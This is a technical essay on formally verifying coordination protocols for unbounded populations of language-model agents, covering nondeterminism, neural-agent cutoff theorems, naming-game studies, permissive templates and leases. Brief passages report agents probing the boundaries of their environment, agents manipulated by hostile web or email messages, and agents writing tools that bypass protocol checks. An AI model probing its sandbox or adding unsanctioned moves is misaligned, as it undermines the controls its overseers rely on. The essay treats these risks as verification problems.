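The dining philosophers problem has no deterministic, symmetric solution. Numbering the forks and having everyone pick up their lower-numbered fork first prevents deadlock, because whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use either has both forks or is waiting for a higher-numbered one, which must be free. But philosophers 1 to n − 1 then start with the fork on their left and philosopher n starts with the one on the right, so a proof must treat philosopher n as a separate template with exactly one copy.

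Another remedy is to have agents choose at random between waiting and retrying, so that they will almost certainly fall out of step eventually. But a template without probabilities can't express "almost certainly", so an ordinary liveness proof can't use this fact.

Even if the harness compares names only for equality, the names can break the symmetry between language-model agents, because a model might give more weight to a message from "lead-architect" than to one from "helper-7". The agents are fully symmetric only if renaming them in every context renames them the same way in the models' output and changes nothing else. Assigning neutral names at random before each run restores the symmetry of the population as a whole, because any agent could then have received any name.

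### How far copies of one model diverge

A template may allow several moves in the same state, so agents that behave differently in the same situation can still be copies. Measuring how agents diverge helps to establish which moves a template must allow, and how easily a test can miss some of them.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times with the same prompt. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. The average score was 0.87 on a scale where 1 means every run called the same tools in the same order. Agreement on the arguments of those calls was lower, at 0.69, partly because a step where two runs used different tools counted as no agreement. Argument agreement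 fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague requests. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. In 60% of the cases where runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether the agent would succeed, but it may not be benign for a protocol. Two runs that search for "Alice" and "alice" have probably taken the same step, while two that write to different files have not.

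In Mehta (2026), *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models answered 200 questions ten times each, using three tools. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Much of this variation is deliberate, because models normally pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, which Mehta set to 0.7. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely token. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with five runs per question, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence every time, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3.

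Agents can also repeat their actions when the configured temperature is above zero. At 0.7, Gemini initially repeated its actions in over 99% of runs, and they began to vary only when Mehta changed a second sampling setting. By late 2026, newer models had replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact figures may not hold for them.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in answers at temperature 0 to the load on the server. A thousand answers to one prompt came in 80 versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the choice of token. An agent's next step can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, which isn't part of the agent's local state. Unless the operator removes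 this effect, the template has to treat the outcome as a free choice between moves.

With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode. That mode also makes runs above temperature 0 repeatable if each request has a fixed random seed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses.

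A proof can apply even if the agents' behaviour isn't repeatable, as long as the template allows everything they do. Repeatability mainly helps engineers replay a failure, and it has a drawback, because agents with identical contexts and seeds could stay in step for ever, like the dining philosophers.

In practice, agents rarely receive identical prompts. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested about 11,150 reworded or rearranged versions of 1,530 questions, none of which was meant to change the right answer. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' answers 19.69 percentage points more often than a new layout, a new order or an irrelevant extra sentence did. This figure is the difference between two rates, so it doesn't show how often answers changed overall. The difference also depends on which model judges the answers, and it was positive in only 20 of 36 settings when a second model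 re-judged a sample.

For safety properties, a rare action can matter more than the average answer. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes 320 runs of two small models with reworded prompts, in which each model kept its general pattern of behaviour. But in a separate test, one model went from probing the boundaries of its environment in 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1 after rewording. Someone who had tried only the new wording could easily have left this probing out of the template. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that every phrasing of an instruction to consider several approaches made the agents reason more, but by a factor of 3.0 to 6.7 depending on the phrasing.

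Wording seems to affect agents less when they have few actions to choose from. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), rephrasing the instructions made little difference to most frontier models on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. Rephrasing made several models do markedly worse on GAIA, where agents can search the web in many different ways. This helps verification, which needs templates with few moves anyway.

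### What to check

It is better to check the agents' versions, tools and permissions in the configuration than in the logs, because logs can reveal a difference between them but can't rule one out. The results of this check hold only until somebody updates the agents or they change by themselves.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| All agents of one kind have the same weights, harness and sampling settings. | Some runs used a fallback model, an old harness or another temperature. |
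| The same state allows the same moves. | The system accepts an operation from one agent and refuses it from another in the same state. |
| The context doesn't change what a move does. | Two agents in the same state make the same call, but its effect on the protocol differs. |
| The state used in the proof has a fixed maximum size. | A file, table or counter in it keeps growing. |
| The list of templates is fixed. | New agents bring new combinations of tools and permissions. |
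| A role meant for one agent can't have two. | A second coordinator starts without an error. |
| Names are only labels. | After the names are shuffled, priority follows the name. |
| Contributors are anonymous, if the theorem requires it. | Messages carry a signature, or replies depend on the sender. |
| The template allows everything the agents do. | A log contains a move that the template rules out, perhaps only after a prompt was reworded. |

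## Checking what changes when the agents learn

A check of the agents' configuration describes them at the time of the check. They then keep reading messages, saving notes and receiving new versions of their model, all of which people call learning. Some of these changes replace the template, while others only move an agent from one of the template's states to another.

### Four kinds of learning

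In the simplest case, training ends before the proof begins, so the weights stay fixed and the proof is about those weights. It doesn't matter how long the training took or how many agents took part.

*In-context learning* is adaptation to the text in an agent's context. An agent that has seen three requests fail may word the fourth differently, although its weights are the same. Its local state and its choice among the permitted actions have changed, but the template is the same.

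Agents can also learn through stored memory, for instance by saving a note that a certain test is unreliable and reading it a week later. A private note changes the agent's local state, while a shared one can affect the choices of every agent that reads it. The templates stay the same as long as the notes have a maximum size and only influence which permitted moves the agents choose. But a note can contain a program, and running it may give the agent a move it didn't have before.

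Finally, further training can change the weights. If the template records what the model does in each state, new weights require a new template. If the template allows every permitted action, new weights change only which of those actions the agent chooses.

### A frozen network, verified for any number of agents

In 2023, Kouvaros left unbounded populations of agents with neural networks to future work. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, then proved a theorem about any number of agents that share one trained and frozen network. Their example is a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. Each agent starts with 3 health points, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if somebody is on guard, but if nobody is, all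 the agents lose 3.

The network learned by deep Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the future reward of each action. Four agents shared the network during training, so each learned to play against exact copies of itself. The network has one input, the agent's health, two hidden layers of four units each, and two outputs, the estimated values of resting and guarding. If every unit has the usual offset, that makes 38 learned numbers. The network's output determines whether the agent volunteers. A hand-written rule then allows a volunteer to guard or rest, and any other living agent only to rest.

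Each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once we know which units output zero, the whole network is a linear function, which a solver can handle exactly. Eight units give at most 256 combinations. The method requires constant weights. If they could change during a run, the solver would have to multiply unknowns together, and the problem would no longer be linear.

To cover every population size, Kouvaros and colleagues keep only the m agents that the property mentions and represent all the others with a single *zero-one agent*. It records whether any of them are in each local state, but not how many. With five health levels, there are 31 possible records, whether the colony has ten agents or 30,000. Counter abstraction would need about 42 billion sets of counts for 1,000 agents.

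Suppose the other agents all have 3 points. If some guard and some rest, the record goes from {3} to {1, 4}. If they all rest, it goes to {4} when at least one of the m agents is guarding and to {0} when none is. This abstract system simulates every real system with more than m agents, so for a property of all runs, only the system with exactly m agents needs a separate check.

One of the two properties they tested was that at least two agents survive in every possible run. It fails after a single step, because the volunteers may all rest at once and drop from 3 points to 0. Forcing volunteers to guard would not help. The agents all start in the same state, so they would all guard, drop to 1 point, and then either all guard again or all rest. Either choice would kill the colony. As with the dining philosophers, identical agents that follow a deterministic rule can't take turns.

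The other property was that some run leaves two given agents alive after k steps. When k is 2, this is true of every colony with at least two agents. When k is 3, 4 or 5, it is false for colonies of two agents and true for larger ones.

The threshold is three because an agent loses 2 points when it guards and needs the next two steps to regain them. Two agents can go from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then to (2, 2), but whoever guards next drops to 0. Three agents can go from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3) and back to (2, 2, 4), and they can repeat this cycle forever if the network volunteers at 3 and 4 points.

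Checking large colonies directly was slow. With six agents, checking three steps took 18 seconds, and the checks for four and five steps each exceeded the one-hour limit. The theorem made those checks unnecessary, because checking systems of two and three agents was enough to answer the question for every size. Checking the abstract system can also be slow. The check that two agents survive in every run timed out at three steps and again at six.

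So the positive result for this network shows only that a good run exists. A safety guarantee would need every run to be good, and the property of that form did not hold. The example still shows that a proof can include a trained network and cover every n.

### Why the number of steps has a limit

The theorem covers only properties about a fixed number of steps. Kouvaros and colleagues take this restriction from earlier work, which showed that the unrestricted problem is undecidable for neural agents. Such agents may have real numbers in their state, and a single real number can serve as an unlimited counter. The number starts at 1, and the agent halves it to count up and doubles it to count down. Two such numbers are enough to simulate a two-counter machine. The guarding game avoids this difficulty because it has only five health levels.

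The limit also matters for the abstraction. If guarding were fatal, the zero-one agent could lose a guard at every step and still record forever that some agents were alive, whereas a real colony would eventually run out of agents. But a colony of k + 1 agents could lose one at each of k steps and still have a survivor, so for any fixed number of steps, some real system matches the abstract one.

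### What the agents can see of one another

The theorem depends heavily on the hypothesis that agents can see which actions occurred but not how many agents took each one. An agent's next state can depend on whether any agent guarded, but not on how many did.

This makes additional agents harmless. If a fourth agent copies everything the third does, the set of actions stays the same, so no agent's health changes. We can keep adding copies until there are 30,000 agents, and the run that worked for three still works.

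If the colony needed a third of its members on guard, three agents could still take turns, but four would need two guards at every step. Those two would lose 4 points in total while the other two regained only 2, so the result for three agents would no longer apply to four.

Counts affect real agents through such things as majority votes, shared budgets and limits on how many requests a service accepts per minute. The server load that can change a model's answers at temperature 0 is also a kind of count. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem has to keep such effects out of the part of the system that the proof covers. The theorem also assumes that all agents act at the same moment, whereas agents on a platform usually act whenever their model replies. Kouvaros and colleagues leave the case of agents that act one at a time to future work.

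Later research covers agents with memory, but only a fixed number of them. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives procedures for verifying agents whose networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next. The procedures can check some properties over an unlimited number of steps by finding either a run that returns to an earlier state, and so repeats for ever, or a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. They are not always conclusive. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) still describes the area's formal foundations as limited. The 2024 theorem appears to be the most advanced result that covers any number of neural agents.

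### Language models that learn in context

A frozen language model can also become a finite template if its context is short enough. Researchers have shown this with the naming game, a standard test of how groups settle on a convention. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't.

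Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and did not mention a population. With 24 agents and ten names, every population except the one running Llama 2 had settled on a name by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

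The agents' preferences changed as their memories filled up, although their weights stayed fixed. With only the names Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By the third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and all 40 populations eventually agreed on M. A test of agents with empty memories would have missed this collective bias. The model treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

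In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) built a complete table of choices for four models. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, an agent has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. They could then simulate large populations by looking up these probabilities instead of calling the model, and the results closely matched direct runs. In this setup, an agent learns in context by moving to a different row of the table as its memory changes.

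Population size still affected the outcome. For the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Large enough populations always chose the same word when they reached agreement. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise reports that random drift is weaker in larger populations.

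Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may recognise the game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that all the models they asked took it for a game between two players, and that a memorised script could not explain why a minority can overturn an established name. The dispute matters for generalising from the naming game to other tasks, but less for a proof, because a template has to describe what agents do, whatever the reason.

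### Thresholds that a zero-one record cannot express

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always played the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the agreement.

| Model | Population | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
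| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 | 16 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures come from ten runs of each experiment (three for Llama 3), and most include only changes that happened within 30 rounds.

With Llama 2, sixteen committed agents were enough to overturn M, but fifteen were not. A zero-one record is the same in both cases because it shows just that some agents remember only M and others always play Q. Any verdict based on it must therefore be the same too, so the abstraction can't represent the threshold.

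Keeping counts would distinguish the two cases, but 24 agents with 1,365 possible memories have more than 10⁵¹ possible sets of counts. Counts alone also wouldn't be enough, because the threshold depends on chance too. A single committed agent might meet the same partner five times in a row and fill the partner's memory with failures. If that makes the partner switch, the committed agent could then convert the others one by one. A template without probabilities has to allow this run, however unlikely it is, so the threshold would be one committed agent.

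Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculate thresholds from the share of agents in each memory state. In a large population that has settled down, the shares satisfy

x_k = Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j) + p Σ x_i Q_k(i),

where x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and p is the share of committed agents. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Q_k(i) is the same probability after it meets a committed agent. The sums run over the uncommitted agents only.

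In populations running a DeepSeek model, committed agents could replace one word with another when they made up 3% of the population, but the reverse change took more than 63%. In a population of 30,000, those shares would be about 900 agents and more than 18,900. The threshold in a small population may be higher or lower than in a large one, and it can vary a lot from run to run, so a trial with 24 agents can overestimate or underestimate the threshold for 30,000.

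These calculations predict what usually happens in large populations, so they don't prove a result for every n. They also assume that any two agents are equally likely to meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the tables of choices for agents on different networks. If agents meet only their neighbours, exchanging two of them usually changes who can meet whom, so full symmetry fails as well.

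### Memories that grow and agents that change themselves

Limiting an agent's memory to five interactions keeps the template small. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a list of words with no such limit. When an agent hears a word, the model's prompt includes the agent's list, and the model answers yes or no. If it answers yes, both agents discard all their other words. If it answers no, the listener adds the word to its list unless it is already there.

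The weights stayed fixed, and only the temperature varied. At a temperature of 0.05, 150 agents running Phi-3 had lists averaging up to 34 words after about 70,000 interactions, and they still hadn't agreed on one word after 175,000. At 2.0, their lists peaked at an average of fewer than four words and shrank to about one within 10,000 interactions. Someone who watched only the agents at 2.0 might build a template with room for ten words, which would be too small at 0.05. The template's limit should therefore come from a limit in the software.

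An agent that can write its own tools may change the template without any new training. A script that runs five permitted commands in a row adds no moves, because the agent could have issued the commands itself. But a script that edits a shared file directly, without the upgrade that Token Coherence requires, adds a move and can let two agents write to the file at once.

Some cases fall in between. A script might check whether a task is free and claim it without letting any other agent act in the meantime. This only removes some possible runs, so a safety proof still holds. But if the script holds a lock while it works, other agents may have to wait, and a liveness proof may fail. The naming-game agents could only pick words, so we can infer little from their drift about agents that rewrite their own tools.

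If an operator gives every agent new weights at the same moment, the agents are still copies of one process. But many operators introduce new versions gradually, and separate proofs for the old and new versions don't cover a mixture. Suppose a job requires two locks, A and B, and old agents take A first while new agents take B first. Any number of agents of the same version can work together without deadlock. But if an old agent holds A while a new one holds B, each will wait forever for the other.

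When each agent trains its own copy of the network, there may be as many templates as agents. In principle, one template could cover them all if the local state included the weights. But the proof would then have to cover every setting that training could reach, and even the guarding game's 38 numbers, at 32 bits each, have about 10³⁶⁶ possible settings.

### When to verify again

Repeating a proof after each round of training is sometimes practical. For example, the five-step checks of two and three guarding agents took just over three minutes altogether. For language-model agents, whether a proof needs repeating often depends on whether the template records the model's actual choices or allows every permitted action.

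| Change | Is a new proof necessary? |
|---|---|
| An agent reads new messages or starts another task. | No, if the template covers everything in the context that affects the protocol. |
| An agent saves more notes within a fixed limit. | No, if the template allows for notes of the maximum size. |
| The limit on notes rises or disappears. | Yes, if the notes are part of the state used in the proof. |
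| Someone changes the temperature or rewords a prompt. | Yes, if the template records the model's choices. Otherwise, only if agents start making moves that the template rules out. |
| An agent writes a new tool. | Yes, if the tool adds a move. For liveness, also if it can make other agents wait. |
| All agents receive new weights at once. | Yes, if the template records the model's choices. A liveness proof also needs another look if it assumes that agents will eventually choose a certain move. |
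| Old and new versions run side by side. | Yes, for the mixture, unless one template already covers both. |
| Each agent trains its own weights. | Yes, unless one template covers everything the agents could learn to do. |
| The population grows. | No, if the proof covers every n. Measured thresholds, such as the number of committed agents that can overturn a convention, need measuring again. |

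## Modelling an agent as a component that may take any permitted action

Engineers can avoid repeating most proofs by leaving the model's choices open. They write one small template, called a *nondeterministic component*, and use a copy of it to represent each agent. At each step, the template may take any action the protocol permits, do nothing, or fail. It assigns no probabilities to its actions, so an action that a model takes once in a million steps counts as much as one it takes at every step.

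This model describes any single agent crudely, but the same model can fit agents with different weights, prompts and memories, so the theorems about identical processes become usable again.

### Why a proof about the template covers the agents

Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the real agents and U the template. The *interface* is the set of operations through which agents affect one another or a shared component, plus anything about an agent that the rules for other agents refer to. In Token Coherence, the interface includes upgrades, writes and fetches, plus each agent's state (Modified, Exclusive, Shared or Invalid). Model calls and private notes are internal.

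An agent fits the template if we can pair each of its local states with a state of U so that four conditions hold:

1. The agent's starting state is paired with U's starting state.
2. Internal steps never break the pairing.
3. Whenever an operation by this agent or another one changes the agent's state, U can go through the same operation and end in a state paired with the new one.
4. Paired states look the same at the interface.

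The claim is that if every agent fits, then n copies of U simulate the n agents running together.

The proof compares the two systems step by step. At the start, each agent's state is paired with its copy's state, and the shared components are in the same state in both systems. If an agent's next step is internal, the copies do nothing and the pairing still holds. If agent 7 upgrades, copy 7 can upgrade too. The other agents react, for instance by becoming Invalid, and their copies can react in the same way. The shared components receive the same operation in the same state, so they can respond identically. The two systems then match again, and the same argument applies to the next step.

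Every finite run of the agents therefore has a counterpart in which the copies carry out the same operations in the same order. If the agents could reach a bad state that is visible at the interface, the copies could reach it as well. A proof that n copies never do, for any n, rules it out for the agents. With E for the shared components, ∥ for "running together with" and ≼ for "is simulated by", the result reads:

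if Aᵢ ≼ U for every i, then A₁ ∥ … ∥ Aₙ ∥ E ≼ U(n) ∥ E.

This argument never compares one agent with another, so agents 3 and 4 may run different models, and their states may be paired with U's states in different ways. Cutoff theorems and counter abstraction need symmetry only between the copies of U. These copies are identical by construction, so they are symmetric as long as E treats them alike. An engineer can therefore check whether each configuration stays within the template, instead of whether 30,000 agents are copies of one another.

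Agents with fewer permissions can share a template with agents that have more. An agent that may not deploy code fits a template that allows deployment, because it never takes that action. The property must then hold even if all n agents can deploy. If it holds only because just one agent can deploy, the population still needs two templates.

### Why learning leaves the proof intact

P(u) is the set of actions permitted in template state u, and π(h) is the set of actions a model might choose after a history h. The agent's own actions stay within the template as long as π(h) ⊆ P(u) whenever h leads to a state paired with u. Training, saved notes and new prompts all change π, but the proof depends only on P. One proof therefore covers every π that meets this condition, including one that changes at each step.

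For the shared file, the pairing can rely entirely on the central service's record. Any agent the record lists as Shared is paired with the template's Shared state, whatever the agent's context contains. If an operator replaces the agent's weights during a run, the record stays the same, so the pairing still holds.

The same reasoning covers agents manipulated into doing something their owners wouldn't want, for example by a hostile message in a web page or an email. If such an agent can still perform only permitted actions, the template already allows for whatever it does next.

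*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) builds this separation into a programming model. The programmer writes "decision makers", each of which picks from a set of valid decisions. Christie and colleagues show that the resulting agents comply with the protocol and can produce every run it allows.

*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for agents with conflicting interests that also leaves choices open. Gopinathan and colleagues start from a program for a book sale in which the seller computes the price with a fixed function and the buyer accepts any price below the budget. They replace both rules with free choices, then add what each side values and use game theory to predict what each will choose. A safety proof needs neither the values nor the predictions, because it has to hold for every choice. The predictions would matter more for showing that agents will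 take part at all, but the work is preliminary, and the researchers have yet to formalise the language's semantics or prove its translation into games correct.

An agent that learns a new move, such as editing the file through a script that skips the upgrade, no longer fits the template.

### The shared file with unpredictable agents

The earlier proof that Token Coherence never has two writers allowed the four actions in any order, so it was already a proof about a nondeterministic template. It applies unchanged to a population of different models, provided that they all access the file only through those actions.

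An agent that fails permanently leaves the counts m and e unchanged, because the record still lists its last state. An agent that restarts in Invalid cannot raise m + e. But if an operator restores an agent from a snapshot taken while it was in Exclusive, the system accepts the snapshot, and another agent has upgraded in the meantime, m + e rises to 2. A template for a system that allows such restorations must include them, and the proof then correctly fails. Parakhin checked a narrower case, because he assumes that no agent crashes while it is in Modified.

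The liveness property "every waiting agent eventually gets the file" is harder to guarantee. The printed actions let another agent take the file from its owner by fetching it and then upgrading, but the prose describes a stricter rule, an exclusive write lock that lasts until the holder commits its changes. A template that holds this lock is allowed to do nothing for ever, which would leave every other agent waiting. A language model holding the lock could block the others in much the same way by getting stuck in a loop of searches.

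It is safer to make the lock service end the wait than to assume that every lock holder eventually commits. That assumption would be a claim about the model's behaviour, and the template lets us do without such claims.

### The 30-second lease

In Parakhin's design, the central service starts a timer when it grants the lock. If no commit arrives within the time limit (30 seconds by default), the service treats the lock as abandoned. It goes back to the last committed version, marks every agent's copy as Invalid and releases the lock. In terms of the counts, the timeout adds a move from any state with m + e = 1 to (0, 0, 0, n). This move lowers m + e to 0, so the single-writer proof still holds for the service's record.

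The former holder may not know that its lease has ended and could try to commit after another agent has taken over, so the service has to refuse late commits. One way is to number the leases. If agent A had lease 41 and agent B now has lease 42, the service rejects any commit marked 41.

The lease limits how long one agent can hold the file, but it doesn't determine which agent gets it next. If the service also keeps a first-come, first-served queue, every agent that stays in the queue eventually gets the file, whatever the others do. But if 30,000 agents ask at once and each holds the file for the full 30 seconds, the last one waits more than ten days.

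An agent that gets the file may also fail to finish its change. Parakhin ran benchmarks on throttled cloud machines where model responses took more than 20 seconds under load. The lease timer repeatedly ran out while agents were still working, and the service discarded valid writes. He would like a formula that links response times, lease length and the probability of losing a write, but he has no model of how response times are distributed.

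No lease length guarantees that every agent eventually completes a change, because the template may always take longer than the lease. To prove that every agent does, we would need a further assumption, for example that an agent always commits within d seconds of getting the lock, with d shorter than the lease. But d depends on server load, which usually increases with the number of agents. An assumption that holds for 100 agents may therefore fail for 30,000, so the proof may not apply for every n.

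A better design has the agent read the file and draft its change without holding the lock. The harness then takes the lock, checks that the file's version hasn't changed since the agent read it, saves the draft and releases the lock. Ordinary software can do this in a fraction of a second. If the version has changed, the agent has to draft again, and a slow agent may keep losing to faster ones. But each failed attempt means another agent has succeeded, so the group as a whole makes progress.

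### A false alarm and how to remove it

A permissive template can do things that no real agent can, so some of the violations a checker finds will be false alarms. Suppose an engineer starts with a template that has only two states, Owner and Other. Any Other may become Owner, and the previous Owner then becomes Other. This is enough to prove there is never more than one writer.

Now the engineer wants to prove that no agent ever overwrites a change it hasn't seen. The checker reports a violation with two agents, A and B. A becomes the owner and writes version 2. B, which still has the text of version 1, then becomes the owner and overwrites version 2 with version 3, so A's change is lost.

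The engineer replays the run on the actual software to find out whether this can happen. The service refuses B's upgrade because its record lists B as Invalid, and an Invalid agent must fetch the file first, so the alarm was false. If the service had accepted the upgrade, the engineer would have found a bug.

The service checked whether B's copy was out of date, but the two-state template does not record this. Splitting Other into Shared and Invalid and allowing upgrades only from Shared fixes the problem, assuming the repaired Fetch, in which the owner passes on its latest text. Every write leaves all other agents in Invalid, and they can leave that state only by fetching the latest text. Every copy in Shared is therefore up to date, and the alarm disappears for every n.

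The general procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Its main drawback is that the template can become very large. Tracking three states for each of 50 files would produce about 7 × 10²³ local states. As long as the rules for one file don't involve the others, proving the property for a single file and applying the result 50 times takes much less work.

A refinement is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. An engineer might see in the logs that agents always reread a file before changing it, and could remove the alarm by writing this habit into the template. But rewording a prompt can end the habit, and nothing would warn the engineer that the proof no longer applied.

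### What does not carry over

The transfer result works for safety properties that are visible at the interface, but it is easy to apply it to properties it does not cover.

Liveness, the property that something eventually happens, doesn't carry over from the template to real agents without a fairness assumption. Simulation only requires the template to match the steps an agent takes, so an agent that never does anything fits every template. A liveness proof for the template may assume that whoever holds the file eventually commits. Someone must then show separately that every real agent, or the software around it, meets this assumption. Freedom from deadlock has the same problem, because an agent may refuse the only move left to it.

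Claims that some agent *can* do something don't carry over from the template to a particular agent either. In the guarding game of Kouvaros and colleagues, three agents could survive indefinitely by taking turns volunteering. A template that may volunteer at any time allows that run, but it also fits agents whose network never volunteers, and a colony of those dies at the first step. For the same reason, a proof that the template can ask a human for help doesn't show that a given agent ever would.

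The template has no probabilities, so it can't support a statement such as "agents lose fewer than 1% of their writes". It's easier to include probabilities for trusted software. For example, if the lock service tosses a fair coin to choose between two waiting agents, the agents' behaviour doesn't change the odds.

A secrecy guarantee proved for the template may not hold for a real agent. Suppose an agent knows which of two companies its client plans to buy, and its template may open the companies' public reports in either order. Under the template, an outsider who sees the order learns nothing about the target, because both orders are possible whichever company it is. But a real agent that always opens the target's report first gives the secret away, even though it takes only permitted actions. Whether a system keeps a secret depends on how its possible runs compare with one another, and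 an agent that uses fewer of them can reveal more. In contrast, a single run can break a rule such as "no agent sends a file to an outside address", so the rule is a safety property and carries over.

The template usually records only a message's type, so a proof can show that a review arrived before the code went live, but not that the reviewer read the code or that the review was right.

### ZipperGen

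Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, apply the same idea to whole workflows. In their system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one program of messages, local actions, conditionals and loops that describes what all the participants do together. A call to a model, a tool or a person is an opaque action with typed inputs and outputs. For example, it may take a text and return a plan and a yes or no. The theory makes no assumption about which plan or answer it returns.

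Each conditional and each loop belongs to one participant, which alone decides how to proceed. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human should review it. If so, the reviewer and an executor receive the plan, work at the same time, and report to an orchestrator. The orchestrator needs the review first, but the executor may finish sooner. The orchestrator could get stuck if it took whichever message arrived first, and it would wait forever if it always waited for a review and the planner had decided against one.

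ZipperGen solves this when it *projects* the workflow into a separate local program for each participant. The projection adds a message in which the planner tells the reviewer and the orchestrator what it decided, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait. Such messages are sometimes unavoidable. If A repeats a loop until its coin comes up tails and B must perform one step per round, B has no other way to learn how many rounds there are.

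Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs together have exactly the complete runs that the workflow describes, apart from these extra messages. They also prove that the programs are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The difficulty is that some participants may have started the second part of a workflow while others are still in the first. Their main lemma shows that the first part can always finish in a way consistent with what has already happened in the second. They checked all the results in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

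The theorems guarantee that a run *can* be completed, but not that it will be. They cover finite runs, so they assume that every loop ends. They also don't show that a model call returns, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. A workflow whose reviewer never answers is still deadlock-free under their definition.

ZipperGen can also let a model write the workflow while the system is running. The same theorems apply, because they hold for every well-typed workflow regardless of who wrote it. In a small experiment, six models had to write workflows that spread a calculation over three calculators:

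(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x), for x = 2 and x = 3.

When x is 3, the calculation divides by zero, and the prompt's instructions were to return 0 as the whole result. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. Three of the models never produced a workflow that passed ZipperGen's checks. The other three produced 28 that passed, and all 28 ran to the end, but six returned −10 because they had set only the division to 0. GPT-4.1 passed the checks at the first attempt in all ten runs, but four of its workflows gave the wrong answer. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the checks would not catch those that remained.

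### Protocols with a variable number of roles

A ZipperGen workflow names its participants individually, and their number is fixed before it starts. The theorems hold for any finite set of participants. Suppose the planner sends its plan to n reviewers, and the orchestrator collects their n critiques in order. For any particular n, this is an ordinary workflow, so its projection is deadlock-free. A script could write out the version for 5 reviewers or for 500, and neither would need a new proof. But ZipperGen has no way to write, check and project the workflow once, before anyone knows n.

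*Session types*, which come from older research on protocol languages, describe a conversation as ordinary types describe data, so that a compiler can check whether each program sends and receives the right messages in the right order. *Parameterised Multiparty Session Types* (Deniélou, Yoshida and colleagues, 2012) adds numbered roles such as W[i]. One line of its notation describes a chain in which W[n] sends a number to W[n − 1], which sends one to W[n − 2], and so on down to W[0].

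The workers in this chain aren't interchangeable. If n is at least 2, the first only sends, the last only receives, and those in between do both. If n is 1, there are none in between, and if n is 0, nobody communicates. Deniélou and colleagues project the chain onto a single description that covers all these cases before n is known. Their type checker always terminates, and programs that pass it are free of deadlock and mismatched messages. The method also handles rings, grids and the exchanges in a parallel Fourier transform. It therefore doesn't need the full symmetry that counter abstraction requires, although it proves a narrower kind of property. *Parameterized Concurrent Multi-Party Session Types* (2012) also describes how to check protocols without first choosing values for their parameters.

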